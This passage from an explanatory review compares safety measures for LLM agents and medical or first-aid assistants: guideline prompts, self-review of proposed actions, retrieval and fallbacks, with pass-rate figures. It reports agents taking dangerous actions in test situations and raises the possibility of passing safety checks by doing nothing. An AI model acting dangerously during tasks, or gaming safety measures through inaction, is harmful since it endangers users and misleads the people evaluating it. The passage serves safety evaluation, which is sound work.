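| Claude 3 Opus | 25.6% | 50.0% | +24.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% | 26.8% | +18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.9% | 16.5% | +11.6 |

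The rates without guidelines are low partly because Tang and colleagues kept only situations in which earlier agents had acted dangerously. The gains are still large. Helpfulness scores also rose, so the agents did not pass simply by doing nothing.

The guidelines probably prompted the models to apply knowledge they already had but were not using. When Tang and colleagues described the same risks in a plain question, the models recognised at least 98% of them. This may explain why fixed rules did better here than retrieved documents did in the laboratory. The rules applied to every task and specified how the agent should behave, whereas a retrieved passage may contain facts that the model has already learned or doesn't need. This explanation is an inference, since these studies did not compare the two approaches on the same task.

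Even with guidelines, the best agent failed in almost a third of the situations. A second safeguard, in which the same model reviewed each proposed action before the agent carried it out, raised pass rates to between 45.4% and 79.6%, but Llama-3.1-70B still failed more than half the time.

### What this means for deployers

A safety measure that works well with one model may not work as well with another. The same kind of safety guidelines added 54 points to DeepSeek-R1's pass rate but only 12 to Llama-3.1-70B's. Claude 3 Opus was the safest agent in the table without guidelines but ranked fourth with them. A company that chose its model before adding the guidelines could therefore have missed the safest option.

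These results suggest that a model update could change whether retrieved rules help, though none of these studies followed a working system through an update. Gemini 2.5 Flash and its successor responded very differently to the same image policy, but the test exaggerates the difference because it used only images the older model had misjudged. An update can also make a measure unnecessary. Vollmer and colleagues expect that guidelines will improve accuracy less as models improve, but that it will still be useful to trace a recommendation to its source.

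Deployers should also count dangerous answers, as well as measuring average quality. When the first-aid model was tested without its specialised training, adding retrieval raised its average score from 1.26 to 1.39. But the number of answers in which at least one of four judges found a dangerous instruction or omission also rose, from 16 to 19 out of 41. Both changes are small enough to be chance, but they show how an average could improve while dangerous answers became more common.

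A system also needs a fallback for when its documents are missing, outdated or off-topic. This is an inference too, but all three problems have appeared in tests. The HIV guidelines lacked some answers, and GPT-5.5 changed most of its correct medical answers after reading outdated documents. Someone has to record expiry dates and check which subjects the collection covers. If the search finds nothing suitable, the system could say so and either answer without documents or refer the user to a person. The safer choice depends on how well the model answers without documents and how quickly the user needs help.

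The fallback itself needs testing. In one version of the first-aid assistant, the model checked its own answers and replaced those it considered unsafe with a fixed message telling the user to keep the person still, watch their breathing and give no food, drink or medicine. The number of answers considered dangerous by all four judges fell from four to two, but the number considered dangerous by at least one judge stayed at nine. The average score barely changed. Salvi and colleagues point out that replacing a dangerous answer with this message doesn't supply a correct one, so it would not help someone stop severe bleeding. For emergencies like that, instructions written in advance by experts, such as those in the American Red Cross's first-aid app, would probably be a safer fallback.
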